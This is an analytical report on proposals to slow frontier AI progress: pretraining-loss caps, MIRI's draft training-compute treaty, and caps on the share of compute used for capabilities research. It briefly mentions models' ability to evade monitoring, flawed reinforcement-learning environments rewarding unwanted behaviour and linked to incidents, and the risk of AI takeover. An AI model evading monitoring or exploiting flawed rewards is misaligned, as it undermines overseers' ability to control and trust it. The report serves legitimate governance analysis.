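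Kaplan also worried that if an agreement capped only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in environments, which are tasks with automatic scoring, and a badly made environment can reward unwanted behaviour. Anthropic uses thousands of environments. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* that Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents, though Kaplan admits the evidence is preliminary and circumstantial. A loss limit could therefore slow progress but raise the risk per unit of progress, and nobody could detect the added risk by looking at the loss.

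He proposed tracking three things besides loss: the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He thinks these would fit with Amodei's proposed wait before labs use new models for research. All three are harder to measure precisely than loss, which is an average of logarithms. Even with access to internal data, METR could estimate the research speedup at Anthropic only within a wide range.

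### What a cap would leave running

Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue if loss stopped falling. It uses 19 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. They have between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Ivanov left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it did not fit on his machine.

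For each model, Ivanov measured the loss of the pretrained version it came from, adjusted to remove the effect of the tokenizer. He then fitted a linear formula that predicts the finished model's score on Epoch AI's public index from that loss and the model's release date. The formula accounts for 90% of the variation in scores. In this fit, a model released a year later than another with the same loss scores 6.9 points higher, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so the 6.9 points are 52% of the yearly improvement, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

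If the result carries over to the leading labs, a loss cap could at most roughly halve the speed of progress, so that a year's worth would take about 23 months. Ivanov does not know whether the leading closed labs follow the same trend, especially once a cap has left later training, and longer reasoning when models are in use, as the only ways forward. Companies would then move researchers and chips to those methods, which would make progress faster than this estimate. But progress might also be slower than estimated, because developers of open models can learn from the outputs of stronger closed models, which kept improving throughout the sample period. A cap that covered everyone would slow that source of improvement too.

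The study also bears on the complaint that OpenAI's test text is all code, which recent models train on more heavily. Ivanov measured loss on three mixes of text, one each of web pages, code and miscellaneous data. Each mix combined three datasets, all newer than any model's training data. The choice of mix barely changed the 52%. Losses on individual datasets agreed less closely, which is a reason to use a broad test text.

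### Making the loss look worse

A common ceiling on capability gives labs a reason to hide how strong their models are, and measuring capability by pretraining loss makes this unusually easy. Kaplan objects that changing the training recipe or the test format can raise the loss without weakening the model, so a lab could escape the limit with very little effort.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would give every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so a single Z in the test text would make its loss infinite, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. Giving these tokens a probability of one in a billion would also raise the loss, with each one adding about 20.7 to the total. If they made up 1% of the test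 text, the average loss would rise by about 0.2. On OpenAI's scale, that would take a model from 0.76 most of the way back to GPT-3.5.

An auditor would notice that trick. Larsen and colleagues, all connected with the AI Futures Project, expect subtler ones and would have technical auditors read the pretraining code and data. The auditors could also give a model extra training to bring out abilities that the company had deliberately obscured. But Larsen and colleagues concede that it may be unclear what counts as gaming. A company might have sound technical reasons to switch from predicting the next token to predicting several at once, or to filling in gaps in a text, and the new model might still do badly on the old test. A company might also train on data that worsens the loss in a way that auditors find hard to reverse.

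It is disputed whether pretraining loss is easier to game than other measures. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thought it was surely easy to raise a model's perplexity while barely hurting the abilities that matter. Davidmanheim replied that a pretrained model's loss is harder to game than most other plausible measures, though a lab could trivially sabotage its score on a particular dataset. The measure is therefore much easier to game if labs know the dataset. Labs can also train a model to fail a capability test, but then the model has to fail at something useful.

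Loss has an advantage over training compute, the other number that drafters might cap. Tenobrus, who works at METR and was speaking personally, pointed out that much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A better method lowers the loss even when the number of operations stays the same.

### Overhang and the case for a limit anyway

Larsen and colleagues analyse a simple version of the proposal, a strict freeze in which nobody trains a model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. After gaming, they worry most about an overhang of methods, because a limit on the loss of finished models gives researchers no reason to stop looking for better ways to pretrain.

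Suppose a lab has been lowering its loss by 0.01 a month when a freeze at 0.76 begins. Its researchers continue at half their usual rate, since they can no longer try ideas at full scale. After a year they have found methods that lower the loss by 0.06, and their next large run reaches 0.70, the edge of Pachocki's window, in one step. Without the freeze they would have reached 0.70 after six months and 0.64 after twelve. The freeze has delayed a loss of 0.70 by at least six months, but it has also deprived safety researchers of the intermediate models they would have practised on. And if a competitor outside the agreement had stolen the methods in the tenth month, it could have gone straight to a loss of 0.71.

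Whether that is a good trade depends on what happens during the extra months. Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained beforehand. They add that the faster progress may never come, because governments or companies might keep the limit in place or lift it gradually. Almost every way of slowing AI creates some overhang. If a company moves compute away from capabilities research, it can move the chips back, and a deployment lag leaves stronger models not yet in use. Pachocki's version would create slightly less overhang than a cap on general capability, because post-training could continue.

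Exempting reinforcement learning limits what the cap can achieve. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that reinforcement learning alone could turn today's pretrained models into an AI that outperforms human AI researchers. Such a system could most likely build smarter successors despite the loss cap, so a durable slowdown would need other limits as well.

They still support the proposal as it stands, if a reasonable third party judges compliance. They rank it below other pacing measures, but expect that others could amend a first standard once its faults appeared, and think the benefit of any real standard probably outweighs the risk of crowding out better ones. They would favour it much more if it also limited progress on pretraining algorithms. Stein-Perlman considers restricting the creation of capable models a fundamentally bad way to pace AI progress, and loss a bad measure even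 for that purpose. He ranks caps on research compute first and deployment lags second. Davidmanheim would first stop all training until everyone has agreed on rules.

### Choosing the text and the first number

Stanciuc (2026) observed in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be set or when it should take effect. He also did not say who would decide whether a lab had reached it. Each lab currently scores itself on private code, so nobody outside the lab could confirm whether it had reached a limit.

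Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test text. Ivanov did something close to this, but he could run the open models himself. For closed models, either the tester gets access to the model or the lab gets the text. A lab that has seen the text knows what its model should be bad at. If the tester has access to unreleased models, somebody could steal them through the tester. The text also has to be newer than the training data of every model tested, so the tester must keep replacing it. Each new text differs in difficulty, so a limit of 0.70 on the old one might correspond to 0.65 or 0.80 on the new one. To carry a baseline forward, the tester would have to run older models on the new text, and labs would need to preserve those models.

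The choice of test text also affects which lab reaches the limit first. If the test text were code, a lab that trains heavily on code would reach the limit before an equally capable lab that trains on a broader mix. Ivanov found that losses on different mixes of text move together, which suggests that this effect is modest, but nobody trained the models Ivanov studied with a limit in mind.

Tokenizers raise the same question of fairness. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. Three OpenAI employees, Yo Shavit, Boaz Barak and Joshua Achiam, quickly replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference was not hard. Davidmanheim's complaint was that, because OpenAI published first, other labs must explain why a rule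 stated in its units needs adjusting to be fair.

Whether a loss limit amounts to a freeze depends on the number chosen. A limit of 0.70 on OpenAI's scale is lower than the loss of the models Pachocki described, so OpenAI could keep lowering its loss until it reached the limit. A limit at the leader's present level would stop the leader immediately and let everybody else catch up. If each lab were held to its own lowest loss as of a reference date, labs would hurry to finish pretraining runs before that date to secure a lower limit.

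Unfinished runs would complicate any of these limits. Engineers usually make smaller updates to the model towards the end of pretraining, which often lowers the loss noticeably. A lab that wanted to look weak could halt a run just before that stage, report the higher loss, and complete the run later with a small fraction of the original compute. A rule against this would have to cover saved checkpoints, and an auditor would have to estimate the loss each could reach with further training.

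Pachocki accepted that publishing gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. The effect on OpenAI's bargaining position depends on how the freeze is designed. Under a common ceiling, publishing weakens that position, because OpenAI cannot easily claim later that its models are weaker than the curve shows. Under an entitlement baseline, OpenAI can use the same curve to claim a larger allowance, and rivals can see how much they need to improve before the baseline is measured. OpenAI and Anthropic both included unreleased models in their curves, so a baseline drawn from those curves would already count internal work.

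Even if only the company measured it, a curve published before anyone has settled the rules is better evidence than one the company compiles afterwards. METR's staff saw Anthropic's pretraining data between August and October. Nathan Calvin, who has no inside information, strongly suspects that METR's unredacted report contains loss scores equivalent to OpenAI's. If he is right, METR has a record of Anthropic's losses from before Pachocki proposed limiting them.

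## Limits on training compute

A lab learns a model's loss and test scores only by training it. But it can estimate before a training run how many operations the run will take, so a regulator can refuse permission in advance. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks), gives this as its reason for capping training compute. MIRI would prefer to limit capability directly, but a dangerous model might be impossible to contain by the time anyone had tested it.

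In 2023 Andrea Miotti, founder of the campaign group ControlAI, and Akash Wasil drafted a treaty that would have banned the development of AI systems using more than an agreed amount of computation. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, worked out such a compute cap in detail for a coalition led by the United States and China. In December 2026 Lifland still listed their draft among the deals worth trying to negotiate.

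### What the MIRI draft bans

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| A training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| A post-training run above 10^23 FLOP, including any further training of a model made before the agreement | Banned |
| Any other run above 10^22 FLOP | Needs approval in advance |
| A run below 10^22 FLOP | Free |
| Running a model that already exists | Allowed, with monitoring of all but small groups of chips |

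The draft defines a training run as any process that adjusts a model's parameters, so it covers reinforcement learning and closes the gap that Kaplan found in limits on pretraining loss. For a run that needs approval, the developer must hand over its code, its data and its estimated total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the facility and approve the run in writing, after checking that it uses only techniques on an approved list. The coalition's technical body can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also exempt work it considers safe, such as self-driving cars or medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP.

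Scher and colleagues also had to decide how to count operations. Chips work faster on 8-bit numbers than on 16-bit ones. A rule that converted everything to 16-bit equivalents would count an 8-bit operation as half, so a lab could fit twice as many under the limit. Their draft counts either the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher, so using 8-bit numbers doesn't let a lab run more operations.

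The lower threshold is out of reach for hobbyists. Sixteen H100s, the largest group of chips that the draft leaves unmonitored, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

### New training rolled back, old models kept

Despite the word "freeze", the limit on new training is well below the level that developers had already reached. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Both were near the frontier but not at it. Under this limit, nobody could have legally trained a replacement for either with the methods of 2025.

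Anyone could still use the original models. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP in mid-2025, and their draft withdraws none of them, because developers have published the weights of many and no government can recall files that people have already downloaded. Governments can stop large modifications, which need many chips, and the separate limit of 10^23 FLOP is meant to do that.

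That limit is tight. DeepSeek built R1 by further training V3, an earlier model that had taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. On these rounded figures, the further training took up to 10^24 FLOP, ten times the draft's limit. But the draft limits each run separately and doesn't add up successive runs on the same model. A developer could therefore make a hundred runs of just under 10^22 FLOP each, with no inspector present, and reach nearly 10^24 FLOP in total. An approval rule that counted all the training a model had received since the agreement would close this gap.

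In effect, the draft combines a common ceiling on new models with an entitlement baseline for old ones. Each company keeps the models it has when the agreement enters into force and need not share them. A country with no strong model could not train one afterwards and would have to rely on published weights or buy access. That makes the draft harsher on latecomers than a ceiling at the leader's level would be.

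### How fast a fixed limit loosens

A cap on operations does not stop capability from rising, because methods keep improving. MIRI's draft uses a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold every year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which places models that took different tests on one scale, estimates that it falls roughly sixfold every year.

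If training methods become *r* times more compute-efficient each year, a run of 10^24 FLOP *t* years from now will produce a model as good as one that would take 10^24 × *r*^*t* FLOP today. Matching a model trained with 10^24 FLOP today will then take only 10^24 / *r*^*t* FLOP.

| Years from now | What a 10^24 run is worth in today's FLOP, at 3× a year | At 6× a year | FLOP needed to match today's 10^24 model, at 3× a year | At 6× a year |
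|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.6 × 10^21 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 7.7 × 10^20 |

At the sixfold annual rate, developers could match today's 10^24 FLOP model after three years using only 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP. That is below the approval threshold, so they could do it without telling any inspector. Sixteen H100s would finish the training run in three to four days.

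MIRI published its numbers in November 2025. If either rate held over the following year, a 10^24 FLOP run in late 2026 can match a run of 3 to 6 × 10^24 FLOP that used 2025 methods. The training compute of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B falls in that range, so the limit may now allow equally capable models, which it ruled out when MIRI chose it. MIRI assumed that the agreement would take one or two years to enter into force, and set the limit low partly to leave a margin for such progress. It also warned that the trend in recent data was faster than threefold a year.

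Both rates come from a period when labs could test ideas at any scale, and progress would probably slow if nobody could run a large experiment. The starting point also affects the estimate. The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gets its much higher figure by measuring how quickly developers match a capability others have already reached. One reader objected that the sample includes models such as Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have made up for inefficient methods with a great deal of compute. Almost any later model looks far more efficient than these.

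To hold capability constant, the coalition would have to keep cutting the limit by the same factor *r*. The technical body's director-general can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto. Scher and colleagues present the veto as protection against pressure to relax the limits, but it can also block the tightening needed every year to hold capability constant. If the two governments disagree, the limit stays the same and the models trained under it keep improving.

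An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same thresholds but a council of 15 members. If they cannot reach consensus on a threshold within 24 hours, a majority of those voting decides. That would make the limit easier to lower or raise. The later draft gives both superpowers a veto, presumably because either would be unlikely to let other countries outvote it on this.

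### Restricting research as well

The draft tries to stop methods from improving rather than rely on repeated cuts to the compute limit. It restricts research that would significantly raise the capabilities of general-purpose AI or dramatically reduce the compute needed to train it. It also restricts work on better AI chips and on training across scattered chips, which would make runs harder to detect. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

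Steady progress is one of three reasons Scher and colleagues give. Another is that progress sometimes jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, which is almost two years of progress at the threefold rate. Such a jump could come with little warning. Finally, researchers might develop an entirely different kind of AI that needs far fewer chips. Without research limits, the coalition would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would be possible and do not think it would be right.

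They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", and it would face serious difficulties. A method that trains a medical model more cheaply may also train a general-purpose model more cheaply, so officials would have to judge what a result could be used for, often before anyone knew. The legal basis in the United States is also uncertain. The closest precedent is the rule that treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone creates it, and US courts have never settled whether that rule is constitutional. The government dropped its 1979 case against a magazine that planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb.

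Inspectors would also look for ideas, which leave less trace than chips. Under the draft, governments would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. That seems feasible for researchers at the top AI companies, whom Scher and colleagues estimate at roughly 5,000. But they also estimate that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and they accept that an unconventional project might need only a few people and ordinary hardware. A reader of MIRI's explanation of the thresholds thought that 10^20 FLOP, about 27 hours on one H100, might be enough to build superintelligence, and concluded that no plan should depend on enforcing a limit that low.

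MIRI's draft would let labs keep their old models, which makes its research ban harder to enforce now than when it was written. In August 2025, MIRI's researchers judged that existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much just by running. By October 2026, METR was guessing that AI accounted for most of Anthropic's acceleration. Under the draft, a lab could keep all the models behind that acceleration. An inspector would have to tell whether a permitted model on a permitted chip was writing ordinary software or looking for a better training method. MIRI recognised that research limits would be harder to verify if the ability to do AI research became widespread. Scher and colleagues add that once models are dangerous to run, governments need controls on running them, which are more invasive than controls on training.

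A cap on training compute with no limits on research would still slow progress somewhat, since researchers need compute to test their ideas. But *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that better algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress, and more training compute and data account for the rest. If that is right, a cap would directly affect only the smaller share of progress.

### Testing a fixed line against Claude

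In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. This is some evidence of how a fixed limit on training compute would have worked in practice. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong discussion thread.

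As recently as early 2025, a training limit of 10^26 operations would have seemed strict. California's AI safety law from that year, SB 53, uses that number to define a frontier model. Early that year, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and that future models would be much bigger, according to a note on Simon Willison's blog. If governments had capped training at 10^26 operations then, Anthropic could still have trained most of its 2026 models.

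But "most" leaves out some models, perhaps the most important ones. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, pointed out that the statement could be true even if Claude Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's strongest line, took more. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26, which is only Nesov's supposition, the cap would have blocked it. Nesov also guesses that methods that became available during 2026 would cut the compute needed for a model of the same quality by about a factor of three, to about 10^26. The cap would then have delayed Fable 5.0 rather than prevented it. At the rates above, methods improve by a factor of three in about seven to twelve months.

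Kaplan also said that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. Nesov, for example, had put the Claude Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26, and has now halved the estimate of the chips involved. Errors of this size would distort a baseline. If drafters let each lab train up to the size of its largest past run, and relied on an outside estimate of 3 × 10^26 for a lab whose true figure was 10^26, the lab could triple its training compute within its allowance and would have no reason to correct the mistake. Drafters also need an actual figure, and a statement that a model took less than 10^26 gives them only an upper bound.

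Entitlements based on past compute also favour wasteful labs. If one lab used 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model that another trained with 10^26, the first gets three times the allowance and can then copy the second lab's methods. A common ceiling favours efficient labs, which get better models from the same number of operations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If so, a common ceiling would suit Anthropic better than an entitlement.

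McCandlish was discussing thresholds that decide which developers must follow safety rules. Anthropic has recommended 10^25 for that purpose since June, and he expects the change to bring in more Claude models. The EU's AI Act already uses 10^25. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that regulators should use a threshold only as a first filter, to pick out models that need closer evaluation, and should update it over time. When a filter is wrong, a company does some unnecessary paperwork or a regulator misses a model. MIRI's draft relies much more heavily on its threshold, because it prohibits training above that level, which leaves no model to evaluate.

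Regulators may also need to raise the compute threshold over time, while a freeze needs it to fall. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from similar projections that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or raise the threshold. If negotiators adopted 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP from existing law because companies already report against it, they would be using a threshold that regulators expect to raise.

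### Finishing before the cut-off

The draft lets companies keep whatever they have trained by the time it enters into force, which gives them a strong reason to train as much as possible beforehand. For example, a hypothetical lab with about 70,000 H100s running at half speed performs roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP a day, so a planned 100-day run would total 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If the agreement takes effect on the 60th day, the run will have reached 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP.

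The draft requires governments to halt any run over the limit, which can resume only with the technical body's approval. The lab might argue that the half-trained model is an existing one, since the draft does not say when a model counts as created. The lab could then add no more than 10^23 FLOP, which would take its chips 48 minutes. Either way the run ends, but the lab keeps the model as it stood on day 60, with 180 times the training compute allowed for a new model.

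A lab that knew the date in advance would do better. It would choose a model small enough to finish in 60 days and complete the final stage of pretraining before the deadline. It could also bring in chips from elsewhere, which would raise the run to 5.4 × 10^26 if the 70,000 chips were a third of its total and it moved the rest. A lab would normally hesitate to take chips away from experiments, because experiments lead to better models later. But this draft bans research into better general-purpose training from the same day, so those experiments would lose most of their value and the lab would have more reason to rush.

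MIRI says the approved list of methods would probably admit techniques that existed before the agreement and exclude later ones. Researchers would therefore also rush to finish their best ideas before it took effect. Each idea that made the list would raise what a 10^24 FLOP training run could achieve for as long as the agreement lasted.

The draft does little to prevent any of this. It has no earlier reference date for models, and its only timetable is six undated stages. In the second stage, the United States and China would notify each other of major training runs, which would reveal a rush but not limit it. In the third, they would negotiate the ban itself, knowing that every run they finished in the meantime would be exempt. If a lab finished a dangerous model just before the deadline, the draft's testing provisions would not apply to it unless somebody trained it further.

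An earlier reference date would remove much of the incentive. If the date were the day negotiations opened, for example, companies could still finish a model after that day, but they could not run it once the agreement took effect. Inspectors could check compliance for a model that exists only on a company's own servers. They could not enforce the rule for a model whose weights are public, so a company that expected to lose the use of its newest model could publish the weights first.

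Lifland would pause AI research and development before negotiating, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. American labs could not then finish larger training runs during the talks, though Chinese labs could. No AI company has yet faced such a cut-off, so nobody knows how much companies would rush to finish runs before one. Anthropic's postponed pretraining run does not help predict this, because no deadline was approaching.

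The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for a numerical cap, offers some evidence of how countries act before a cap takes effect. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in July 1974, and it limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976. Between January and mid-March 1976, the United States carried out at least six tests above that limit, including one of more than 500 kilotons. It would have made some of them anyway, and both countries had tested large devices for years. Still, weapons designers used the 21 months before the limit took effect to finish work that would soon be illegal.

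The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 has also been cited as a precedent for setting limits below existing levels. It made the naval powers scrap warships listed by name, but a dispute over one newly built ship led to concessions for other countries. The American proposal of November 1921 would have scrapped the Japanese battleship *Mutsu* as incomplete. Japan had commissioned the ship a few weeks earlier and insisted on keeping it. The other powers agreed, and in return the United States completed two battleships it had offered to scrap, while Britain built two new ones. An exemption for one lab's nearly finished model would probably lead its rivals to ask for the same.

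## Caps on the share of compute used for capabilities research

Researchers find better training methods largely through experiments, most of which are too small to be covered by a cap on training runs. MIRI's draft would restrict the research itself. In November 2026, Larsen and Dean proposed limiting the compute used for it instead. A company could research any topic, but all its work on making models more capable would have to fit within a fixed percentage of its compute.

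### Logging, sorting and auditing

The company first builds a database of every job that runs on its chips. Each entry lists the type of chip, the time, the person or account responsible, and the GPU-hours used (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). For research jobs, the company also stores the code and data, with pointers to any jobs or AI agents the job started, so an auditor can trace a chain of agents back to its origin. For customer requests, it records the model, the number of tokens, and whether the text is later used in training. It also keeps the conversations, unless it has promised the customer not to retain data.

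Chips differ in speed, so the company converts GPU-hours into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. Suppose it does research on 10,000 new chips and serves customers on 10,000 H100s. Research takes 50% of its compute if every chip counts equally, 67% if a new chip counts as 2 H100s, and 71% if it counts as 2.5. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their conversion ratios.

AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs. Larsen and Dean count compute as capabilities compute if it improves capabilities at all, even if it also helps safety. This includes experiments on algorithms, producing and filtering training data, training stronger models, and running models in support of any of these. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle, including spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

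It publishes the result, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, its estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Larsen and Dean would also have it describe about 30 non-capabilities projects, sampled at random in proportion to the compute they use. If the draws are independent, a project that takes 10% of the non-capabilities compute has a 96% chance of appearing among the 30, and one that takes 1% has a 26% chance. If the larger project were split into ten parts, the chance that at least one part appears would still be 96%, although each part might look less suspicious alone.

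Larsen and Dean would first put the disclosures in the safety frameworks that companies publish under California's SB 53, then later move them to financial filings or another channel where false statements bring real liability. Executives could still lie, and staff could mislead executives. But Larsen and Dean expect that a chief executive who is liable for the number would check it carefully.

The second half of the proposal is the cut. Larsen and Dean illustrate it with an example company:

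| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that also feeds training | 2% | about 1% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that watch for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customers get most of the compute that the cut frees. Compute for safety research nearly triples, but it started so low that it is still much less than the company uses for capabilities research.

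### A delay of about a year

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI faster and faster, by a year. They think this is most likely too little to prevent AI from taking over. They would use the year to put a more durable regime in place, such as MIRI's agreement. They are not very confident in any detail of the proposal.

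A calculation shows why the delay might be about that long. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Suppose a company's compute grows fourfold a year, and the cap cuts the research share from 64% to 15%. Its researchers would have 15/64, or 23%, of the compute they would have had without the cap. The company had that much research compute ln(64/15) / ln 4 = 1.05 years earlier, so in January 2027 its researchers would have as much as they had in December 2025. They would stay about a year behind for as long as the cap lasted. With threefold growth, they would be 16 months behind.

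Progress may slow by less than the cut in compute, because researchers would keep the methods and models they had in January 2027 and drop their least useful experiments first. In Tadepalli's formula, where progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, cutting compute to 23% while labour stays the same reduces the speed of progress to 52%. But AI agents now do much of the labour, and they run on the same capped chips. If labour fell in proportion to compute, the speed would drop to 23%. On the first day of the cap, it would probably be somewhere between these two figures.

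The proposal assumes that capabilities research needs a lot of compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this need one of the strongest objections to the idea that AI could keep accelerating its own progress without more hardware. If AI systems doing the research could replace most experiments with reasoning, a cap would slow them less, though their reasoning would also use capped compute.

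A share cap lowers research compute once, after which research compute grows as fast as the company's total. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In models like this one, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of task length. A share cap slows neither growth rate after the initial drop, so it is not a freeze.

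### The denominator

A cap that limits capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute needs no reference date, because the percentage applies to whatever compute the company has in each reporting period. A company that buys chips before the cap takes effect therefore gets no permanent right to use them for research. But the allowance grows with the company's total compute. A company with one million H100-equivalents may use 150,000 for capabilities research, and if it expands to two million, it may use 300,000.

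The alternative is an absolute cap at a past level. The table compares the two caps for a hypothetical company that had a million H100-equivalents in January 2027, used 64% of them for capabilities research, and quadruples its total every year.

| | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 16,000,000 |
| Research compute with no cap | 640,000 | 2,560,000 | 10,240,000 |
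| Allowed under a 15% cap | 150,000 | 600,000 | 2,400,000 |
| Allowed under an absolute cap at the January 2027 level | 640,000 | 640,000 | 640,000 |

The percentage cap is much tighter for the first year. By February 2028 it allows more than the absolute cap, and in January 2029 it allows 3.75 times as much. An absolute cap of 150,000 would be at least as strict as the percentage cap throughout, but drafters would have to justify the number.

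The absolute cap at the January 2027 level is an entitlement baseline, so each company has a reason to move chips from serving customers to research just before that month. A company could do this in days because it would not need to buy more chips. The percentage cap creates no such incentive, since moving chips to research in December would not raise the company's limit.

A cap on the share gives companies a reason to run more chips for everything else. Under a 15% cap, every 85 chips that serve customers or do other permitted work allow 15 for capabilities research, or about 0.18 research chips each. Suppose a chip costs 100 and a research chip is worth 300 to the company. Each chip serving customers is then worth an extra 0.18 × 200, or about 35, because of the research it allows, so the company could sell that chip's work for 65 and still break even. Customers would get cheaper service,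 which is partly what Larsen and Dean intend, but the company would also do more capabilities research than if it had charged the full price.

Drafters also have to decide which chips count toward the total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates the compute that developers use for research and inference, and notes that this differs from what they own, because some rent most of their compute. If a cap counted owned chips, a company that rented nearly everything would have almost no allowance, while an owner could claim an allowance for chips it had rented out to others. Epoch AI also estimates compute for Google DeepMind rather than for all of Google. If a lab with a million chips could add three million that its parent company used for search and advertising, 15% of the total would be 600,000, or 60% of the lab's own chips, and the cap would barely restrict it. Counting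 idle chips would create the same problem on a smaller scale, because a company could raise its allowance by keeping spare racks switched off.

Although a percentage cap doesn't depend on a company's past compute use, it preserves the companies' relative positions. A lab with four times its rival's compute gets four times the research allowance. Smaller labs would do better under a single absolute limit for every company. *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends a hard cap on each company's total research compute, a progressive tax that makes research steadily more expensive as a company approaches the cap, and a limit on individual training runs as a backstop. It also recommends letting regulators adjust the limits as evidence comes in. That would give companies a reason to lobby for higher limits.

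The two caps also differ in what happens if a government lifts them. The company in the table could multiply its research compute by 4.3 whenever a percentage cap ended. Under the absolute cap, it could multiply its research compute by 4 after one year and by 16 after two. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* makes a related criticism of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a US–China deal that would pause software progress while both countries accumulate chips. If the deal collapsed, the accumulated chips would make the acceleration much faster than if there had been no deal. Both caps have the same weakness because they limit only research compute and allow total compute to keep growing.

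### What counts as capabilities research

Such a cap also depends on which activities count as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress. The restriction should still do so when companies relabel or adjust their work to escape it. Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given job, even if they disagree about how much the job contributes to AI progress.

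The simplest definition that meets all three counts everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield reject it because they think companies should be able to use the remaining compute to improve safety, and because serving the public spreads both the power of the models and knowledge of what they can do. So they exempt narrow safety work and narrow product development, among other things. They would be willing to drop either or both of these exemptions if they cause too many disputes.

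They do not try to identify exactly which jobs improve capabilities, because they think the boundaries are too fuzzy. They would rather count a harmless job against the cap than exempt one that speeds up progress. They also think it matters little how the definition treats activities that use very little compute.

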